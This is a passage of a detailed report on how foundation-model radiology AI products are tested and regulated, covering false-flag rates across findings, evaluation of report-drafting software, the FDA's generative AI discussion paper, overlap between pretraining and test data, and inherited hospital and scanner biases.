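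Aidoc used the same design for K253578, which covers pneumothorax, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms, and shoulder fractures or dislocations. The summary the FDA published lists 280 scans per finding, drawn from 772 different scans at six US sites, but again gives no scan-level rate. The same calculation with four findings gives about 11%.

Eleven small networks with the same eleven specificities as the foundation model would also produce 266 false flags per 1,000 clean scans. Separate networks might make less closely related errors, which would spread those flags over more scans. Separate products also make the total easier to overlook, because each maker tests one finding and nobody has to add up the results. If a hospital ran K252970, K253578 and Aidoc's rib fracture and aortic dissection programs on the same contrast scans of the trunk, and their errors were independent,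 about 40% of scans free of all 17 findings would get at least one false flag, even though all four products had passed their tests.

A combined model can still reduce false alarms if it is more specific on each finding than the networks it replaces. A company that advertises fewer false alerts for this reason needs to run both systems on the same ordinary scans, at thresholds where they detect the same share of disease, and count the scans on which each system raises any false flag. Aidoc's summary for K252970 has no such comparison.

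### Seven findings on one shared set

The company a2z makes a2z-Unified-Triage (K252366), which flags seven findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. According to Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025), the company tested all seven findings on one set of 675 scans from 643 patients at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan, and a third settled disagreements. The 510(k) summary does not use the term "foundation model". Innolitics infers that the product uses something like one from how the company describes its data, which is weak evidence.

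Each finding appeared in 11% to 17% of the scans, so each specificity is based on well over 500 negatives, about four times as many as in Aidoc's test. There are fewer positives, so the sensitivities are less precise. For acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), the specificity of 95.8% has an interval of about 94% to 97%, while the sensitivity of 92.2%, based on 77 positives, has an interval of about 84% to 96%.

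Five findings needed an AUC above 0.95, while free air (gas that has leaked from the bowel into the abdomen) and small bowel obstruction needed sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Free air passed with a specificity of 88.6% at the balanced setting, a false flag on more than one in nine negative scans. At the balanced settings, and the only setting Innolitics lists for hydronephrosis (a swollen, blocked kidney), the combined false-flag rate is about 29% if false flags are independent across findings, with bounds of 11% and 33%. Seven findings can thus produce more false flags than eleven, and free air alone accounts for much of the difference.

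Because the experts labelled every scan for all seven findings, a2z could count the false flags on clean scans directly. But there may be few clean scans. The seven findings have 636 positives between them, so if no scan had more than one, only 39 of the 675 scans would be free of all seven. A test set with a lot of disease is useful for measuring sensitivity, but it is a poor guide to what a normal working day would look like.

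### Marks on a chest X-ray

DeepHealth's Chest XRay is a detection device, so it marks the location of suspected findings on the image. Imaging Technology News lists four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), and abnormalities of the mediastinum and hilum (the central chest and the roots of the lungs) and of the pleural space (which surrounds the lungs). European hospitals already use the same underlying model under a European approval on more than 2.8 million examinations a year, though that figure doesn't measure its accuracy.

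Scoring depends on whether the test checks location. If a patient has a nodule in the right lung and the software marks a rib on the left, a triage test that checks only whether the scan contains a nodule would count the result as correct. A detection test has to compare the mark with an outline drawn by experts, and would count one miss and one false mark. The tester must decide in advance how close a mark has to be, and must count false marks per image, because one X-ray can have several. Such a device usually needs a reader study. With four categories of finding, that study could show that nodule detection improves while readers waste time on false pleural marks, so an overall gain is not enough to justify each category.

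Sensitivity for a broad category can be high even when sensitivity for one condition within it is low. In an invented example, a test includes 100 pleural abnormalities, of which 80 are fluid and 20 are pneumothoraces, and the software marks 78 of the fluid cases and 12 of the pneumothoraces. The sensitivity for the category is 90%, but for pneumothorax, the more urgent condition, it is 60%. An auditor can check for this problem by asking for separate results for each condition in a category, including Aidoc's category for shoulder fractures or dislocations.

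### When the output is a written report

All these products choose from a fixed list of findings. Drafting software instead writes a radiology report from the scan, and a radiologist then edits and signs it. Nobody can list all the reports the software might write, so no set of sensitivities, however large, would fully describe its performance.

In a hypothetical example, experts agree that a chest X-ray shows four things to report: a small pneumothorax on the right, consolidation at the base of the left lung, a normal heart, and a feeding tube that ends in the wrong place. The software drafts: "Small left pneumothorax. Left basal consolidation, unchanged. Normal heart size." The draft omits the tube, which could be the most urgent item on the image. It also puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, and a doctor who relied on the text could insert a chest drain into the healthy side. The word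 "unchanged" has no basis, because the software never received an earlier X-ray. Models learn to write such comparisons from their training reports, in which radiologists often refer to previous scans.

Counting the words such a draft shares with the radiologist's own report is a poor way to score it, though it is the easiest. "Small left pneumothorax" and "small right pneumothorax" share two of their three words, and adding the word "no" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

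A better method breaks both texts into separate statements and matches them. In the example, the draft makes four statements (a left pneumothorax, a left basal consolidation, no change since an earlier scan, a normal heart). Two are correct, and the draft covers two of the four things the experts wanted. The tester still has to decide whether the wrong-sided pneumothorax counts as one error of location or as two errors, an omission on the right and an invention on the left. Errors about a misplaced tube and a slightly enlarged heart should not count equally, so experts usually have to grade each error by the harm it could do.

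Specificity has no obvious equivalent for free text. A draft does not mention thousands of conditions that the patient does not have, and counting each one as a correct negative makes little sense. Testers can instead report the number of serious errors per 100 drafts, or the share of drafts with at least one. They can also convert drafts into a checklist of common findings and calculate sensitivity and specificity for those, but this leaves the rest of the text untested.

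Rare errors are the hardest to rule out. If a tester examines 1,000 drafts and finds no statement that names the wrong side of the body, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a department that produces 100,000 reports a year would have 300 drafts with this error. A product that reports a fixed list of findings also makes rare errors, but its maker knows which ones to look for.

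The radiologist is supposed to catch these mistakes, so the signed report matters more than the draft. A company can test signed reports by having radiologists report the same scans with and without drafts and asking independent experts to compare the two versions. Counting the radiologists' edits is a poor substitute, because an unedited draft may have been correct, or the radiologist may have missed the same finding that the draft omitted.

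### Designation, clearance and the products so far

Software that turns a radiologist's dictated findings into prose may not be a medical device. However, the US exemption for some decision-support software does not cover programs that analyse medical images, so a program that draws its findings from the image cannot rely on it.

In 2026, three companies working in this area received the FDA's breakthrough device designation: Cognita (reported in March), Aidoc (in June, for First Read) and Harrison.ai (in November). *Diagnostic Imaging* describes First Read as X-ray reporting software. The outlet has also reported a designation for a generative vision language model that takes in chest X-rays and produces text.

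The FDA grants designation to devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions and that meet a further criterion, such as having no approved alternative. Designation gives the company more contact with reviewers and priority in the queue. To sell the device, the company still needs authorisation through one of the ordinary routes, with the evidence that route requires. The FDA bases designation on what a device might do, often before the main tests have taken place.

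The FDA does not appear to have cleared a product that drafts radiology reports from images. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". That may be slightly too broad, because *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) says the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product, which is not for radiology, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the language model does not make the medical decision. MedTech Dive may have left it out for that reason, or because a cleared device is not necessarily on sale.

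UpDoc's design suggests how a company that makes report-drafting software might make its product easier to test. The software could choose from an approved list of statements and use the language model only to join them into readable sentences. The company could then test each statement as it would test a triage finding, and also test the wording. The model might be as broad as before, but the company's claim about the product would be narrow enough to check. The draft would be less useful to radiologists because the list would leave out unusual findings.

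### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 FDA asked the public how it should handle devices whose output is open-ended. The web page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The page also leaves open whether FDA's current legal powers cover the paper's ideas.

The paper sorts a device's functions along two axes: their activity and the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains both with the FDA's examples. The activity axis has four positions. The first is information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke. The second is information that directs action, such as a strongly worded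 recommendation to seek emergency care. The third is taking action under a clinician's supervision, such as assigning a diagnosis or starting a set of orders, and the fourth is taking such action autonomously. On the harm axis, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A drafted radiology report is hard to place on the FDA's two axes because its sentences vary widely in both what they do and how much harm they could cause. A sentence describing a harmless cyst only gives information, while "Suspected aortic dissection, urgent surgical review advised" directs action. One could also argue that a draft that names a disease is already assigning a diagnosis under supervision. If the FDA rated the whole product by its most dangerous plausible sentence, nearly every drafting tool would rank high on both axes, and makers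 would have good reason to restrict what their software can write. The FDA is also considering ranking measurements and signal processing higher on the harm axis because users often cannot check them, which could affect a draft that gives the size of a nodule to the millimetre.

The FDA borrows its approach to testing from the way medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test a trainee's knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, then watch the trainee work under supervision. The equivalent for a device would begin with benchmarking, or large-scale testing away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might include, in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability, and the behaviour of systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Several apply closely to drafting reports. For example, the FDA would treat false confidence about an uncertain matter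 as a safety failure. It would also want repeated runs on the same input to see whether the answer changes. This check is hardly needed for a locked triage model, which gives a scan the same score each time.

The next stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches of increasing rigour:

- retrospective tests on real patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the software runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its output
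- standardised encounters with actors
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial

Shadow deployment suits report drafting well because the department's radiologists already produce a signed report for every scan, and a draft they never see cannot influence them. It would not test whether they catch the software's mistakes when they are given its drafts.

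In both stages, the maker would test the finished device as clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. How much evidence a device needs would depend on where it falls on the two axes.

Where an output has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. The median clinician is the easier standard to meet. A drafting model could also match that clinician's error rate while posing quite different risks, because most of radiologists' errors are things they failed to see, whereas the model may also describe things that are not there.

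The FDA would also accept another language model as the judge of a device's output, provided that it was independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics wants to go further by having experts grade about 1,000 reports and using those grades to train a model that grades the rest, which would make searching for rare errors affordable. But even an independent judge will mark a correct finding as invented if the radiologist missed it and the judge compares the draft only with the signed report. Human experts would still have to check the images for a sample of the cases where the two reports disagree.

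The agency left open the question of sample size and the larger question of whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. It says that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells this kind of work and says that the change would save its clients money. Its argument has some force for rare errors, which no affordable study will find in advance. It is weaker for common errors, because a few hundred scans would reveal them before any patient was exposed, and because monitoring only works if someone in the hospital checks drafts against the images and reports the mistakes.

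Another proposal covers device makers that buy someone else's foundation model. The model's developer could voluntarily file confidential details with the FDA, including the origin of its training data, and device makers could refer to that file with permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA doubts that developers have much incentive to file.

### Replies from industry, lawyers and doctors

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

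The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance." The Chamber asks the FDA to refine them, use them to set expectations for evidence, and exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device from the scheme. It also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products.

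Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a developer cannot tell from the discussion paper's grid whether its software is a device, how much evidence each region of the grid calls for, or how the grid relates to the existing low, moderate and high risk classes. The risk class matters for report drafting because it helps to determine which route to market is open. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question something more basic, the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, individual states license doctors, so the FDA invites this objection when it borrows the language of medical credentials.

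In an earlier round of this debate, after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways for generative AI, while AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The AMA, which represents US physicians generally, has called for oversight in proportion to risk. The College's position fits the testing problem better, because the existing radiology rules call for a standalone test and sometimes a reader study, and both assume that someone can define a correct output beforehand.

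Formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance later still, and that in the meantime it made policy through individual decisions. If that happens again, the first company to get a drafting product authorized will strongly influence how the FDA tests the rest, because later applicants will cite that product as their predicate and try to match its goals.

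## Pretraining data and the independence of the test

To show that its test scans are new to the model, a company that builds on a foundation model has to compare the test patients with both its own fine-tuning patients and everyone whose scans were used in pretraining. The pretraining data usually cover far more people than the fine-tuning data, and the company may not have a list of them.

### How test cases get into pretraining data

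Suppose the company with the rib fracture product buys 300 test scans from a hospital, and the developer of the product's backbone had already bought that hospital's archive of unlabelled CTs. The same scans may be in both collections. Even if the company perfectly separates its own fine-tuning and test data, this overlap will remain because it arose before the company started work.

The two collections can also contain scans of the same patient taken on different dates. Someone who breaks six ribs in March may have a CT that day and another in May. If the March scan is in the test set and the May scan was in the pretraining data, no image appears twice, but the network has already processed that patient's ribs, old surgical clips and healing fractures.

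The pretraining and test data may come from the same hospital even if they have no patients in common. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA warns that a model can learn features specific to a scanner or clinical site, and that this is hard to notice when the test data contain the same features. The test score may then be accurate for that hospital but too high for others.

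Public collections are the best-documented source of overlap. Large, varied sets of medical images are scarce, so researchers use the same ones for pretraining and evaluation. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound models, includes a table of which test datasets each model was pretrained on. OpenUS was pretrained on four of the twelve and SAMUS on two. The table omits three other models because their developers do not list the datasets they used. DINOv3, a general image model, has no ultrasound images in its training data as far as its developers know, but the benchmark describes it as "not auditable". The benchmark marks the combinations of model and task with no known overlap, so readers can look at those results separately.

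A device maker can also create an overlap itself through continued pretraining, which Phuntsho and colleagues include among the ways of adapting a foundation model. The device maker gives the backbone more broad training, often on unlabelled images, before fine-tuning it. If it uses scans from its partner hospitals, it may not think of them as training data and may leave them out when it checks the test set for duplicates.

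External validation is vulnerable for the same reason. A hospital that supplied no scans for fine-tuning may have supplied thousands for pretraining, so the test data in some of the 173 externally validated studies that Phuntsho and colleagues counted could be less independent than they appear.

### Images, reports and labels

The harm from pretraining on a test scan depends on what the network was given alongside the image. Masked autoencoding may produce a slightly better embedding of that scan than of an unfamiliar one, but it provides no information about whether a rib is broken. If the developer instead paired the scan with its report, and the report mentions "acute fractures of the left fourth to seventh ribs", the network has been trained on the answer to the test question.

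Both kinds of pretraining are common. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn from images together with radiology reports, laboratory results and health records. Some developers also use expert labels. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, trained it on more than a million annotated images. A company that tests a product built on MedSAM therefore has to ask whether the training data included experts' outlines of its test images.

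Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) report the most careful measurements so far in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. They audited models that give written answers to written questions about images. To check the images, they searched 1.85 million figures from open-access biomedical papers for close matches to the test images in three public question sets. They chose these figures because, by their account, nearly every open model of this type with biomedical training data has used them.

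In one question set, SLAKE, the search flagged 19.8% of the images, but only 4.2% when a second, stricter network did the comparison. Xu and colleagues looked at all 20 images that either network had flagged. At least 19 of the matches showed a different patient in the same view, for example two frontal chest X-rays, and only one might have been a true duplicate. The models gained no consistent advantage from the matches, since two of the four assigned a higher probability to the correct answers on the flagged images than on the rest, and two assigned a lower one.

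This is good evidence that similar-looking images of other patients do little harm. It is almost no evidence about the effect of true duplicates, because Xu and colleagues found at most one.

A model trained on a public question set may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. The text test therefore compared the published order of 4,999 questions from OmniMedVQA with 10,000 random shuffles. Five medical and general models all assigned a higher probability to the published order, while BLIP-2, an older general model with no known medical fine-tuning, did not. The public copy of OmniMedVQA is labelled as training data, so developers were free to use it, but it can no longer serve as an independent test of these models. On the three sets intended for testing, only one of twelve combinations of model and question set gave a robust signal.

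Xu and colleagues did not measure how many points the text exposure added to the models' scores. The view that reports and labels do more harm than images therefore rests mainly on how the training works. The argument is strong because only reports and labels contain the answer, but there is not yet enough evidence to put a number on the difference.

### How much an overlap changes the score

If the overlap and the scores on each part are known, the effect on the total is simple to calculate:

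observed score = overlap share × score on seen cases + (1 − overlap share) × score on unseen cases.

Suppose 20% of the test cases were in the pretraining data, and the software gets 99% of those right and 90% of the others. The observed score is 0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 90% = 91.8%. The software will be right for 90% of new patients, so the test overstates its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The overstatement equals the overlap share multiplied by the gap between the two scores, here 0.20 × 9 percentage points. If having seen the cases did not help the software, the gap is zero and even a complete overlap does not inflate the score.

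An error of 1.8 points is smaller than the sampling error in most device tests, but a larger test would not reduce it. If the test had ten times as many scans and the same proportion of them overlapped, the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value.

The formula also gives a worst case for a published result. In Aidoc's 2024 rib fracture test, the software missed five of 104 positive scans. Nothing indicates that any of the scans were in the pretraining data, but suppose that a fifth were, and that the software got all of those right. All five misses would then be among the other 83 scans, and the sensitivity for new patients would be 94.0% instead of 95.2%. If half the positive scans had been in the pretraining data, it would be 90.4%. An overlap can inflate sensitivity only a little when the software makes few errors. Both estimates are still well above Aidoc's goal of 80%,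 although that goal applied to the lower end of the interval.

The AUC is more exposed to overlap with the pretraining data because it compares every positive scan with every negative one, so a single overlapping scan affects many comparisons. If 20% of the positives and 20% of the negatives were in the pretraining data, 36% of the pairs would include at least one such scan. The lower end of the interval for Aidoc's 2024 AUC result was only half a percentage point above its goal, so a small overstatement could have decided whether the software passed.

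A company should score the seen and unseen cases separately, but a test of this size is unlikely to show clearly whether familiarity made a difference. Suppose 21 of 104 positive scans were seen in advance, and the software misses none of those and eight of the other 83. These results are about as close to the 99% and 90% in the example as whole numbers of scans allow. Even if familiarity made no difference, all eight misses would fall among the unseen scans about 15% of the time. Removing the overlapping cases before the test is more reliable than measuring their effect afterwards.

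### Looking for the overlap

Patient identifiers are the best tool when they are available, because only they reliably link scans of the same person taken on different dates. But hospitals normally replace names and record numbers with codes before releasing scans, and may use different codes for each buyer, in which case only the hospital can match them. If a patient was scanned at two hospitals, even a hospital's own key can't link the scans.

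A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Two identical files have the same hash, so a company can compare millions of scans quickly without exchanging the images. But a change to a single pixel or to the text stored with the image produces a completely different hash. If one developer saves the scan at lower resolution, or converts it from the hospital's format to an ordinary picture file, the hashes no longer match. Perceptual hashes change only slightly when the image changes slightly, so they still work after such conversions. But they also produce false matches in radiology, where thousands of normal chest X-rays look alike.

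Xu and colleagues used an embedding search, which compares numerical summaries of images. It can find cropped or compressed copies, but it has the same difficulty with images that are meant to look alike. In their audit, the share of SLAKE images flagged varied almost fivefold depending on the choice of network. The less strict network also flagged 4.9% of another question set that they considered clean. Someone has to inspect the matches, and they did not regard their own inspection as final, since a radiologist or a record of each image's origin could still show that it was wrong.

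When nobody has the pretraining data, an auditor can only look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. The shuffle test does this, but it requires a model that assigns probabilities to text, so it can't be used on a triage network that only scores scans. Such tests also need a comparison model that cannot have seen the data. Xu and colleagues tried two methods that look for questions that are suspiciously easy for a model. Two of the models had identical lists of the 25 easiest SLAKE questions, which at first looked like evidence of shared training data. Xu and colleagues withdrew that interpretation after BLIP-2, the comparison model, produced much the same pattern. A similar control showed that the shuffle test had raised a false alarm because of the order of the questions in one set.

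The simplest protection is for the company to collect its test scans after the developer has finished the backbone. None of those scans can then have been in the pretraining data, so no search is needed. Earlier scans of the same patients may still be in it, which the company can address by using a hospital that supplied nothing for pretraining. Reusing an old test set gives up this protection. The scans behind Aidoc's 2024 rib fracture clearance almost certainly date from before January 2023, so their dates alone don't rule out their use in pretraining CARE1.

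### What "distinct in time or center" covers

In the summary for K252970, which the FDA published in January 2026, Aidoc repeats its statement that the test cases were "distinct in time or center" from those it used "to train the algorithm". Aidoc describes this product, which covers eleven findings, as fine-tuned from a foundation model, so it matters whether "train" includes pretraining or only fine-tuning.

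The statement probably refers to fine-tuning, because Aidoc describes the training in the same summary as work on labelled images, each tagged for the presence of the finding. The summary does not describe the pretraining data. If the statement covers only fine-tuning, the test scans, or other scans of the same patients, could still have been in the foundation model's pretraining data.

Even if the claim of independence is read more generously to cover pretraining data, a patient scanned in two different years could be in both the training and test sets. Aidoc had explicitly ruled out this overlap for its first rib fracture product in 2021.

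Aidoc also wrote that it had sequestered the test data from "algorithm development activities". If the company counts pretraining its foundation model as algorithm development, this would mean that the test scans themselves were not used in pretraining. Aidoc may well have given the FDA a fuller account in the confidential submission. For the public record, it would be enough to add that no patient in the test set contributed an image, report or label to any stage of training, including pretraining.

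### What the FDA asks about pretrained models

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance briefly addresses pretrained models. It recommends that a company explain any pretrained model it used, specify the dataset used for pretraining, and state how it obtained the model. This information belongs in the software description in the submission, which hospitals do not see.

The agency covers independence in a separate part of the draft, on data management. It asks for evidence that the company kept the test data out of development, and recommends that test data generally come from sites not used to develop the device. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for site names and collection dates for both training and test data.

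The draft does not make clear whether the rule about different sites covers pretraining. The FDA defines "development" as training, tuning and the evaluation of tuning. Pretraining is a kind of training, so a strict reviewer could include it. A company whose base model was pretrained on the archives of fifty American hospital systems would then need test scans from other sites. A more lenient reviewer could accept a submission in which the company names the pretraining dataset but compares the test set only with the fine-tuning data. The passage on pretrained models does not include a request to compare the pretraining data with the test set. Adding one would be a small change and would close the gap.

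The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made the final version one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began that month. The FDA had placed it in the second tier on an earlier list. The recommendations will not be binding even when final, but a reviewer can ask for the same information while assessing a submission.

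### Base models from another company

Aidoc developed CARE1 itself, so one company should be able to find both the pretraining and test records. Other device makers license a base model from a supplier such as HOPPR, or download an open one. In that case, the supplier knows which collections it used, the device maker knows which scans are in the test, and the hospitals hold the keys that connect coded scans to patients. None of them alone can check whether a patient is in both the pretraining and test data.

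The device maker and the foundation model's supplier can work together to check whether test scans were in the pretraining data. The device maker should not send the scans themselves, since the supplier might use them to train the next version. It can send hashes instead, or both companies can ask the hospital to match their coded patient lists and report only the number of matches. Either check is much easier to arrange in the purchase contract than after a dispute.

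With an open model, device makers may have no contract and no one to ask about the pretraining data, so they may have to rely on general arguments about what the data could have included. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic chest X-rays, makes such an argument. It uses MIMIC-CXR, a well-known chest X-ray dataset, to test image generators that were pretrained on enormous collections of web images. The paper calls an overlap between the pretraining images and MIMIC-CXR "highly improbable" because users must sign an agreement to get MIMIC-CXR, which keeps it away from web scrapers, and because general models perform poorly on medical images without further training.

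Neither reason involves checking the data. The first is fairly convincing for web-trained models, but not for medical foundation models, whose developers can sign the agreement like anyone else. The second is weaker, because a model could have trained on a few hundred thousand X-rays among billions of photographs and still perform poorly on them, especially if no reports came with the images.

A written inventory would reduce the need for such arguments. Aidoc mentions a software bill of materials in the cybersecurity part of the K252970 summary. This list of a product's software components helps a hospital check whether a newly discovered security flaw affects it, but it does not normally cover training data. A similar list for models could contain the following entries.

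| Entry | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the base model, the date its training ended, and a hash of its weights | Which network the product contains, and whether the test scans are newer |
| Each pretraining collection, with its source hospitals and dates | Whether test patients or sites could be in it |
| What came with the images (nothing, reports or labels) | Whether the network could have seen the answers |
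| Continued pretraining by the device maker | Whether the device maker added data of its own |
| Collections withdrawn since training | Which data nobody can search any longer |
| Searches for overlap, with the method and result | How far to trust a statement that there is none |

Suppliers may regard much of this as a trade secret. MedTech Dive reports that building on a third party's model can make it hard for both the device maker and the FDA to know how that model works. To help with this, the FDA floated confidential filings by suppliers in its August 2026 discussion paper. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists these "foundation model device master files" among the topics of the discussion paper's 26 questions.

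According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing under the proposal would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness on its own. But a device maker that cannot read the file cannot compare the pretraining data with its test set. The FDA would have to make the comparison, or the supplier would have to do so and report the result. The FDA also limited the paper to devices that use generative AI. A triage product that only flags scans might fall outside any policy that follows, although its base model's pretraining data might also overlap with its test set.

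### When source data are withdrawn

A hospital may end its agreement with a model supplier, a patient may withdraw consent, or the owner of a public image collection may take it down. Deleting the images does not change a model already trained on them. To remove their influence with certainty, the supplier would have to repeat the pretraining without them, and each device maker using the model would then have to fine-tune and test its product again. If the model is open, copies of the old weights would stay in circulation whatever the supplier did.

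Deletion also makes the audit harder, because if the supplier destroys the scans and keeps no record of them, nobody can later search them for test cases. The supplier can avoid this by keeping a list of hashes and coded patient numbers, though some withdrawal agreements may forbid even that. A device maker depends less on what the supplier retains if it searches for overlap before buying the model and keeps the result. European rules add further duties, which a later section covers.

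### Small networks with public starting weights

The same questions apply to a small model but are usually easier to answer. If the network starts from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the device maker only needs to compare its own training patients with its own test patients, and it should have both lists.

Some public starting networks were trained on medical images instead of ImageNet. A developer can download a small network trained on a public set of chest X-rays, fine-tune it on private scans, and then test it on the same public set. The test would be compromised even though the network is small and task-specific. The first stage of training probably used the labels as well, which is more worrying than exposure to the images alone.

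A foundation model can also influence a small network that contains none of its weights. Phuntsho and colleagues mention foundation models used only as teachers or labellers during training. Suppose a company has a large model label 50,000 chest CTs and trains a small network on the results. If the large model had been trained on the test patients' reports, some of that information could reach the small network through the labels, though probably diluted. The company's complete list of training scans would still show no overlap with the test set.

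A small model is therefore easier to audit at this step because it has fewer records to check, as long as its maker can account for its starting weights and labels. But a foundation model whose developer kept a full list of patients and sites could be easier to audit than a small network downloaded from a public website with no description of its training data.

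## Errors and biases that adapted models inherit

A backbone can pass on faults to the products built on it even if its pretraining data included no test scans. For example, a company might attach a rib fracture layer to a backbone. Some of the numbers in the backbone's embedding of each CT vary with fractures, and others vary with the make of scanner, the hospital, or the patient's age and sex, because pretraining on unlabelled images captures whatever makes one image differ from another.

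Fine-tuning then gives weight to the numbers that predict the labels. Suppose most of the company's fracture cases came from a trauma centre with Siemens scanners, and most of its normal scans from a clinic with GE scanners. A number that tracks the scanner make would predict the label quite well, so the output layer would rely on it. At a third hospital that uses only Siemens scanners, the software would raise too many false alarms. Small networks can learn such shortcuts too, but here the backbone already encodes the scanner make before fine-tuning.

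The method of adaptation probably affects how much an adapted model inherits. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, argue that a frozen backbone is more likely to pass on its biases because the way it computes features cannot change. Updating the backbone might override them, but ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to remove a feature that helps predict the training labels. Some device makers cannot update the backbone because the supplier returns features for the images they send but does not release the weights.

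### Testing for inherited signals

The standard test for inherited bias has two steps. First, researchers freeze the backbone, compute image embeddings, and train a simple classifier to predict the hospital, scanner or patient group from them. If the classifier does much better than chance on new images, the embeddings encode that information. Second, researchers measure the finished disease detector's errors separately for each group.

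The second step is necessary because a detector may ignore a trait that its backbone encodes. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, built several detectors for eight chest findings on one frozen backbone, Rad-DINO. When the detectors used only the backbone's early layers, a classifier could predict race with an AUC of about 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the late layers. Yet the early-layer detectors had some of the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. The study used one backbone and one hospital's data, but it still shows that an auditor cannot infer unfair errors from the first step alone.

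*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar result for privacy. Three backbones encoded age, race and sex, but the strength of the encoding for a given patient did not predict how much the model leaked about that patient. Privacy leakage is different from a wrong diagnosis, so this result supports the general point only indirectly.

A more direct test changes the trait and keeps the patient the same. Nobody can do this with age or race, but a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on two scanners. That is one reason the evidence on hospital and scanner signals is strongest in pathology, where specialists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue.

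### Hospital and scanner signals in pathology

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. Sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show that lymph node slides from one Dutch hospital are much more purple than those from another. The colour difference has no medical meaning, but it shows which hospital a slide came from.

For *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten models on 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. From the features of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type only 83% of the time. They also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in the embedding and calculated a robustness index:

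R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

A value above 1 means that the embedding is organised more by biology than by hospital. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, scoring 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

De Jong and colleagues then linked the hospital signal to errors. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and checked which neighbours had caused each mistake. For the two cancers available from all five centres, a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if the hospital has no effect. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. A commercial product would use a more sophisticated classifier, so this result is better evidence of how the error arises than of how often a product would make it.

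PathoROB, a larger benchmark, followed later in 2025, and Nature Communications published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, PathoROB covers about 100,000 patches from 34 centres and 28 biological classes. Simple classifiers identified the source hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy from the features of 20 foundation models, and none of the models was fully robust. In one case, a detector labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that was associated with healthy tissue in the training data.

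*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes the different robustness index that PathoROB uses. This index counts only neighbours that match a patch in either class or hospital, but not both, and gives the share that match in class. Its maximum is 1, so Virchow2's score of 0.861 is not a decline from the 1.2 it scored on the earlier index.

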